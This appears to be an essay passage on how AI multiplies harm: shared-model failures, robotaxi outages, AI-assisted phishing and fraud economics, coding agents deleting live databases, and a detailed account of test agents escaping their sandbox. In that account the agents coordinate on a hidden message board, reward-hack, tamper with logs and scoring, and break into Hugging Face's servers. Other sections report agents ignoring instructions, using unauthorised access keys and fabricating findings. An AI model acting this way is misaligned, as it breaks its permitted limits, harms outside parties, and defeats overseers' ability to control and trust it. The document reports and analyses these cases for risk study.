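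Employers can lose from sharing an algorithm too. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that hire one person each, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm often has a different favourite who is still available, and a first choice is on average better than a second choice. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither adopted it. A much more accurate algorithm would still be an improvement.

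Raghavan has since co-written a defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. It adds that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a mathematical model of hiring and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

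This defence works best where people compete for a fixed number of places. Patients don't compete for correct diagnoses, so no other patient benefits when one is misdiagnosed. A patient who seeks a second opinion from another copy of the same model may well get the same wrong diagnosis again.

### Robotaxis that fail together

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but robotaxis have repeatedly failed in groups. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. This safeguard could handle scattered requests, but so many cars asked at once during the outage that the workers fell behind, and waiting cars blocked traffic. Waymo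 suspended its service until the next day, though it said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into moving traffic. There were a few light collisions but no reported injuries to passengers. Baidu's robotaxi service blamed a "system failure" without giving details. Its cars depend on a central management system as well as their own computers, so a central fault can stop many cars at once.

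San Francisco's next large jam came on 4 July 2026, after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the holiday traffic, and that several ran out of charge and needed a tow. One resident reported sitting in traffic for two hours. At least two of the cars drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire. The crowds would have caused delays anyway, so the robotaxis caused only part of the jam.

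The failures on freeways were potentially more dangerous. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) gives the dates.

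California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the driverless operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but kept its cars on ordinary streets. It told Paoletto (2026) that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

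The known harm from these failures is mostly stranded passengers, blocked streets and some damaged cars. This would not noticeably change the injury rates that make Waymo look much safer than human drivers. But those rates exclude freeways, and a few months without incident there could not show how often a car would hit a road worker. Injury rates also don't count people harmed when a stalled car delays an ambulance. The fault of December 2025 could be deadly if it recurred in a power cut during an earthquake, when many people need rescuing at once.

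The failures also had different causes. Several cars made the same wrong decision at the work zone, while in Wuhan the cars apparently lost a service they all needed. In both San Francisco jams, an unusual event caused trouble for many cars at once. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to 15 cities. Human drivers meet such situations too, but they improvise in different ways, so some get through and others can follow.

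Officials can now order driverless cars to leave or stay out of an emergency area, under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This should help when the cars are still moving, but it would not have helped in Wuhan, where they could not move.

### Robodebt: one rule, hundreds of thousands of debts

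Shared errors can occur without advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, usually a year. The scheme spread each total evenly across its period and treated any mismatch with the person's own reports as a sign of overpayment.

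For example, someone might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while claiming benefits. Averaging would assign them 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing. Unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, they would have to repay benefits they had been entitled to.

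Staff had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week. A federal judge approving a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, and had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt demands gave evidence to a royal commission, which in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

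The software did what officials wanted. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but officials and ministers went ahead. They removed most of the human checks and made the people accused disprove the debts. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal would have tested the method in open court, but the government did not appeal and kept applying the method to everyone else.

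Robodebt was therefore a human wrong that automation made much larger. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before automation, but an employee examining each case might have noticed that a person had worked only half the year. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed more than two decades to reach 433,000 people.

### Doctors and opioids

People also make the same mistakes, because they learn from the same teachers, follow the same fashions and obey the same orders. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. But the models' shared failures were most common on the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' showed no clear difference by skin tone.

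Doctors in the United States made a shared error on a far larger scale than any robotaxi failure when they overprescribed opioid painkillers. From the 1990s, drug companies, medical organisations and pain specialists encouraged doctors to treat pain more aggressively and told them that addiction was rare. Much of the reassurance rested on a five-sentence letter published in a medical journal in 1980, which reported only four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received opioids. The letter provided no evidence about people who took the drugs at home for months. In 2017, Pamela Leung and colleagues found that 72 percent of the 608 later publications citing the letter used it as evidence that addiction was rare.

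American pharmacies dispensed about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012, the peak year. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nearly 280,000 people died of overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2021. Many had also taken other drugs, and some had never had a prescription, so doctors did not cause all of these deaths. Even so, these deaths show that separately trained professionals can make the same mistake for years, with far worse results than any known case of AI copies failing together.

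AI systems may also inherit shared human errors, because they learn from what people write. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subjects closely resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, though five subjects are too few to be sure. A medical chatbot trained on the literature of the 1990s would probably have repeated the claim that addiction to prescribed opioids was rare.

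But prescribing varied widely among doctors. In 2015, the highest-prescribing American counties dispensed about six times as much opioid medicine per person as the lowest-prescribing ones. Some patients were therefore much less exposed, and researchers could compare places to see what heavy prescribing did. If every doctor had relied on the same AI model, much of that variation would have disappeared, and researchers would have lost one way to discover the mistake.

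## Hacking and fraud by people who use AI

Robotaxis and medical chatbots mostly do harm by mistake. In hacking and fraud, a criminal intends the harm and the AI system contributes by following instructions. People committed both crimes long before they had AI to help them, so the claim that AI adds nothing new looks strong here. The main argument against it is that criminals could pursue more victims with AI, because it is far cheaper than the skilled labour that has limited them.

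### Who is worth attacking

A criminal who wants money will target someone only if the expected takings exceed the cost of the attempt. If a fraudster spends $300 worth of working time on each tailored approach and succeeds once in 50 attempts, only people who can lose at least $15,000 are worth targeting. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to 10 cents and the success rate stays the same, the threshold falls to $5, so almost anyone with a bank account is worth targeting.

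This is the reasoning behind Carlini's example of tailored phishing. Carlini adds that most people are unwilling to cheat the elderly out of their life savings, so scruples as well as wages limit the number of fraudsters. AI might also raise p, because a criminal could train a model on which messages had fooled their readers, much as developers already train chatbots to give replies that people prefer. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, applies the cost argument to hacking and calls skilled labour the main constraint on the number of attacks.

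The calculation covers only the cost of approaching a victim. A fraudster also has to collect and launder the money, and AI may not make those steps much cheaper. People may also become warier as tailored messages become common.

### Can AI write a better phishing email?

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, who expected to receive marketing emails. Some received an ordinary phishing email, some received one written by human experts, and others received one that an AI system had written after researching them online. The AI emails did exactly as well as the experts' emails, and both did far better than the ordinary one.

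That result is less impressive than it seems. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a true gap of 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI system wrote a separate message for each person. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, which come from 2024 models.

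Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to about 7,700 addresses at a university as part of its security training. This time, people wrote individual messages too.

| Share of recipients who clicked | Generic email | Personalised by AI | Written by human experts or researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
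| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% (one email for the group) |
| Czybik and colleagues | 4% | 10% | 24% (individual emails) |

The human writers were more than twice as successful as the AI system, although their result is based on only 99 delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that a criminal could run privately, and gave them only what a web search for each email address returned. A stronger model would probably do better. The recipients knew a phishing exercise was coming, which may explain why they clicked less often than the people in the 2024 study.

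Although the AI emails were less than half as convincing, they were about nine times cheaper per victim who clicked. The researchers needed almost 12 hours to write 100 individual emails, whereas the AI system produced 4,010 for about $120, or 3 cents each. Each click therefore cost about 30 cents with AI. Without AI, each click took half an hour of work, or about $2.70 at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use to represent cheap labour.

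To estimate profits from phishing, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payment, a figure they borrowed from legitimate marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. An email with a 54 percent click rate would then earn about $1.70 on average. An expert who spends half an hour on each email would make about $3.40 an hour, less than the Russian wage. Someone who spends one minute supervising each AI email would make about $100 an hour.

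This exaggerates AI's advantage when the targets are similar, because an expert can send them all the same message, as the experts in the experiment did. AI's advantage is greatest when every target needs a different message. AI is also profitable only on a large scale. Heiding and colleagues estimate that the labour needed to build their system cost about $16,000, and under their middle assumption about payments, a criminal would need roughly 10,000 targets to recover that.

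How much AI appears to help an attacker depends on what is measured. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing what people achieve with AI by what they achieve with ordinary tools such as search engines. In the 2024 experiment, 56 percent of recipients clicked on AI emails that a human had checked, compared with 54 percent for the experts' email. That is a ratio of only 1.04, so a safety test that measured only how persuasive each email was would have shown almost no benefit from AI. But researching and writing to one person took about 34 minutes by hand and less than three minutes with AI, a ratio of more than 12.

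### Romance scams and forced labour

In a romance scam, the scammer spends weeks building an emotional relationship with the victim by text message, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these operations in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most were low-level scammers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, often by copying from scripts. Syndicates were already using language models widely.

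Gressel and colleagues then had 22 participants exchange messages with two partners for a week. Participants thought that both were human, but one was an AI system. They trusted the AI partner more, and 46 percent (ten people) did what it asked, compared with 18 percent (four people) for the human partner. The sample was small, and agreeing to a request in a study is very different from handing over one's savings. Still, the experiment suggests that AI can do the most labour-intensive part of the scam at least as well as the people who do it now.

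The other 13 percent of the staff persuade victims to invest, launder the money and manage the business, and their work still limits how much the syndicate can grow. If AI took over everything else and the syndicate moved all its workers to these tasks, it could handle at most seven or eight times as many victims. Automation could also reduce the demand for trafficked workers, and an estimate of added harm would have to weigh that benefit against the losses of the additional victims.

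AI also makes it easier to combine scams. OpenAI disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run several frauds at once, according to Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026). The network's operators posed as romantic partners, gambling companies and police officers demanding fines.

### An estimate for all cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues apply their formula for expected harm to ten types of cybercrime. They use a baseline of $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline comes from earlier research that combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. It therefore includes the cost of defence, but leaves out theft of trade secrets and damage to reputations.

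The estimates for each type of crime cover how many extra attempts AI makes possible and how often those attempts succeed. The table shows four of the ten types. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Type of crime | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80bn | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2bn |
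| Business email fraud | $85bn | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | $55bn | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.3bn |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large firms | $100bn | 10% | 50% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| All ten types | $500bn | | | | $67.9bn |

Phishing shows how the terms combine. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, and Anterola and colleagues hold the damage per success constant at $10,000. AI adds 16 million attempts, which would do $16 billion of harm at the old success rate. AI also raises the success rate, which adds another $3.2 billion.

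They assumed most of these inputs. They chose the number of attempts, the success rates and the damage for each crime so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, and they also chose the percentages of extra attempts. One input with an outside source is the 60 percent success rate at large firms, which comes from a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten trials. Even if the model had failed every time, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from the less sophisticated crimes.

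Given the confidence interval for the baseline alone, the added harm could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI does nothing to help defenders. If it prevented half of the added harm from less sophisticated crimes, the total would fall to about $43 billion. But they apply the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If AI also helped existing criminals, so that all 80 million ordinary phishing attempts succeeded 12 percent of the time, the total would rise by $16 billion. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how modest changes in cheap, common crimes could add tens of billions of dollars in harm.

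*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers ten ransomware groups that each attack 200 targets a year, succeed 6.4 percent of the time and do $800,000 of damage per success, or about $102 million in total. Researchers can check such numbers by calculating what the criminals would earn. At an average ransom of $165,000, each group would collect about $2.1 million a year, which is a plausible criminal income when shared among ten members. Victims lose almost five times what the criminals gain, so an attack that is barely worth a criminal's time can still be very costly to society.

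### Espionage with little human work

Investigators have also caught hackers using AI in real operations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company discovered in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

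People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its claims, which slowed the operation.

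PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security experts doubted the 80 to 90 percent figure. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, but not how much work its members did elsewhere. The figure also measures Claude's share of the effort rather than added harm, since state-sponsored groups had broken into similar organisations without AI. If the figure is right, the same hackers could run five to ten times as many operations, or fewer after accounting for the time they spent checking Claude's work.

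Later cases involve people with fewer resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that state-sponsored hackers have lost their advantage in skill over lone criminals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated AI systems rather than for their technical skill.

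If that is right, many more people can now attempt serious attacks. But the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which chose these cases because they were unusual. Anthropic warned that they "aren't typical misuse", according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The company also knows only about the users it catches, so the number of bans is weak evidence of how many it misses.

### The attack wave of autumn 2026

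Government agencies began to report a broader increase in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to commercial models.

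Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That daily rate was more than seven times the rate in the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek (December 2026).

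Three governments independently noticed the same trend, so a change in publicity alone is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear how much of the increase AI caused. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published what share, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. The figures also count reports rather than losses, and hundreds of minor breaches could do less harm than one attack that shuts down a hospital.

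### What AI-assisted fraud has cost so far

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has begun to count AI-related losses separately. In its annual report for 2025, it recorded about 22,000 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $893 million. That was about 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion in losses from all internet crime reported to the center.

The $893 million figure leaves out some losses, because victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote a message or imitated a voice, and many never report the fraud. It also includes money that some of these fraudsters would have stolen without AI, which is not added harm.

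The FBI's 4 percent is hard to compare with the increase of nearly 14 percent that Anterola and colleagues calculate for cybercrime as a whole, because the FBI's figure covers reports from 2025, while they model a more capable system that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Recorded losses from AI-assisted fraud are still small compared with losses from fraud in general. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that accounts linked to scams laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, most of it probably through human labour.

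Large cyber losses were growing before AI could do much hacking. *Sovereign by necessity* cites a 2024 finding by the International Monetary Fund that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017. A rise in losses after 2025 would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers would have to compare it with the earlier trend.

### Three million sexualised images

The clearest case of high-volume misuse involved sexualised images rather than hacking or fraud. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to make such images, often by altering photographs of real women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

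The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted, used an AI tool to help classify them, and scaled up the results. About 65 percent of the sample counted as sexualised, with a margin of error from sampling of less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less precise because it depends on only about 100 images in the sample, but allowing for sampling error alone, the true number would still be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

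The definition creates more uncertainty than the sampling. It included images of people in swimwear or underwear. The group also did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed a real person who had not consented. The New York Times used a narrower definition and a slightly shorter period, and estimated that at least 1.8 million images sexualised women. Both estimates are in the millions of images, but the number of people harmed is unknown.

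People could make such pictures before AI, but they needed time and some skill. If a practised editor took ten minutes over each one, 3 million images would take 500,000 hours, or the work of more than 5,000 full-time editors over the same 11 days. Nobody would have hired that many editors, so most of these images would probably never have existed without AI. This makes them stronger evidence of added harm than most fraud statistics, because the same criminals might have committed fraud by other methods.

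### How well can defenders keep up?

Britain's cyber agency gave the best reply to fears about AI hacking in the same statement that described the rise in attacks. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This supports the claim that AI has not created new kinds of cybercrime, though the amount of harm could still change. If attempts increase tenfold, defenders must cut the success rate by 90% just to keep the number of victims constant.

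Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in, and limiting what each account can reach. Large organisations often do this already, but small firms and private individuals often don't, and falling costs are making them newly worthwhile to attack.

Defenders can use AI too. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that it would work in practice, because a filter that blocked one genuine email in 20 would pass the same test about 40 percent of the time. The commercial filter that the university actually used did much worse, flagging one of the 3,949 emails in the study by Czybik and colleagues.

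People also learn to avoid phishing emails. At that university, 5 to 7 percent of staff had clicked on generic phishing emails in 2024, compared with about 4 percent in the new study, though holidays and unused accounts may explain some of the drop. The AI-personalised emails still fooled 10 percent. Heiding and colleagues conclude that language models increase attackers' incentives much more than they help defenders, but add that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

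## Speed: AI agents that cause damage before anyone stops them

People and companies can adapt to a wave of phishing over months. When a program does damage by itself, they may have only minutes. The severity of such a failure, h in the formula for total harm, depends on how fast the damage builds up and how long it lasts:

loss = damage per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop it

If a clerk enters two wrong payments a minute and a supervisor notices after an hour, the firm has 120 payments to correct. A program that makes 2,000 wrong payments a minute reaches that number in 3.6 seconds, so the supervisor would have to react 1,000 times as fast to keep the loss the same. This calculation assumes that damage builds up steadily and that nobody can undo it. It underestimates the damage if the fault spreads to other machines, and overestimates it if a backup restores everything the next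 day.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-known example involved ordinary software rather than AI. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders activated a disused program that no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept trading. In response to 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

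Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They did not know the cause, so they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old program then started on those as well. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and Knight ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. At the average rate of loss, a control that stopped trading after one minute would have prevented about 98 percent of the damage.

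Slow human misconduct can cost even more if it stays hidden. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, concealed unauthorised bets for more than a year. The bank discovered them in January 2008 and lost 4.9 billion euros, about 15 times Knight's loss.

### The flash crash and automatic halts

Programs can also do damage by reacting to one another, even if each works as designed. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In their official report, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. The investor's program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

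High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of as many contracts had taken the same investor more than five hours, when people entered some of the orders by hand and the programs took price and time into account.

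The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Some individual shares fell much further, a few to one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those just before the crash. The report did not fully settle the cause. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

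Regulators responded by automating trading halts. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any major stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, and a more refined system later replaced this rule. Similar feedback between automated systems could cause rapid escalation in war, where nobody can undo the damage.

Prices are easy to monitor and pausing trading does little harm, but no single number shows when something has gone wrong with an AI agent that edits files, runs code and sends messages.

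### Coding agents that delete company data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating live databases from those used for development.

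In April 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent had run into a login problem while working on a test version, and used an access key it found in an unrelated file. The deletion also removed the backups, because the hosting company stored them with the data. The company later recovered the database.

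People make the same kind of mistake just as quickly. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software code, was working late to repair a copy of a database and deleted the live database by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained. GitLab's regular backups had failed, and the company permanently lost about six hours of its users' changes.

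A delete command runs equally fast whoever issues it, so speed does not distinguish the agents from the engineer. But the engineer confused two machines, whereas Replit's agent ignored an instruction and the agent at PocketOS used a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. Neither companies nor researchers publish how often agents or engineers delete data per hour of work, so nobody knows which do it more. Keeping separate backups and requiring a second approval before any irreversible action works against both.

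A more serious deletion happened during a security test. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model found a real company with the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

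Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. This is Anthropic's own assessment, based largely on simulated tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. It is the most serious known case of AI agents doing damage that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were OpenAI models trying to do better on a test.

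The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them in a form less likely to refuse and without the safeguards used in its public products. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The agents found ways out, reached the internet and left messages for one another on a shared internal system. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used this system as a message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

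| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild the message board after a repair had erased it |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
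| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it had detected earlier that week |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, and makes this public the next day |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and data. The agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

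Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. A person would need about 35 working days to carry out that many at one per minute, eight hours a day. The agents did most of them over a weekend, because hundreds of agents ran at once and could run day and night.

The delay in stopping the agents mattered at least as much as their speed. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and about seven weeks after an OpenAI team first noticed the messages. The people who handled an outage in early July did not know what that team had seen and allowed testing to resume after repairs. OpenAI had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made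 this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been quick enough for an attack that unfolded over days, but a 30-minute delay at Knight Capital would have cost about $300 million.

Defenders can also use AI to save time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion using a language model that sorts security alerts, then used AI agents to analyse the records in hours rather than days. Its first attempt at the analysis failed because commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, so it switched to a model it ran on its own computers.

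### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. Some training had made this worse. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

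Another cause was persistence. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. During the incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents that worked on a task for longer tried increasingly risky methods and took up goals suggested by other agents.

Most of the agents had already gotten the answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

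The outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reached a similar view of the motive. They found that agents developed a general method of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. But the three investigators spent a total of only six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

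### What would a human tester have done?

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A human intruder who wanted money might have done far more damage with the same access, for example by locking the company's files and demanding a ransom.

But the fairer comparison is with a security professional taking the same test. People under pressure sometimes cheat on tests. In 2011, Georgia state investigators named 178 teachers and principals in a cheating scandal in Atlanta's public schools, where staff had corrected pupils' answers to raise scores. Breaking into another company to find the answers is a much bigger step. Professional testers normally work under an agreement that lists the systems they may attack, and they know that going beyond it can be a crime. After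 several days without progress, most would probably report that the task seemed impossible.

Some agents did show this kind of restraint. Several described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and stayed out of it, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent paused because the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A professional tester would know that a fellow tester cannot authorise an attack on another company.

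No experiment has put people in the same position, but the share among professional testers would almost certainly be far lower than 700 out of 1,200. That figure overstates how readily the models attack outsiders, because all 1,200 agents had already used a forbidden channel. OpenAI had also removed much of what normally restrains its models, so a closer human equivalent might be a tester chosen for having few scruples about hacking. OpenAI later found that a model compromised infrastructure on this test less than one-hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

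### Tens of thousands of incidents

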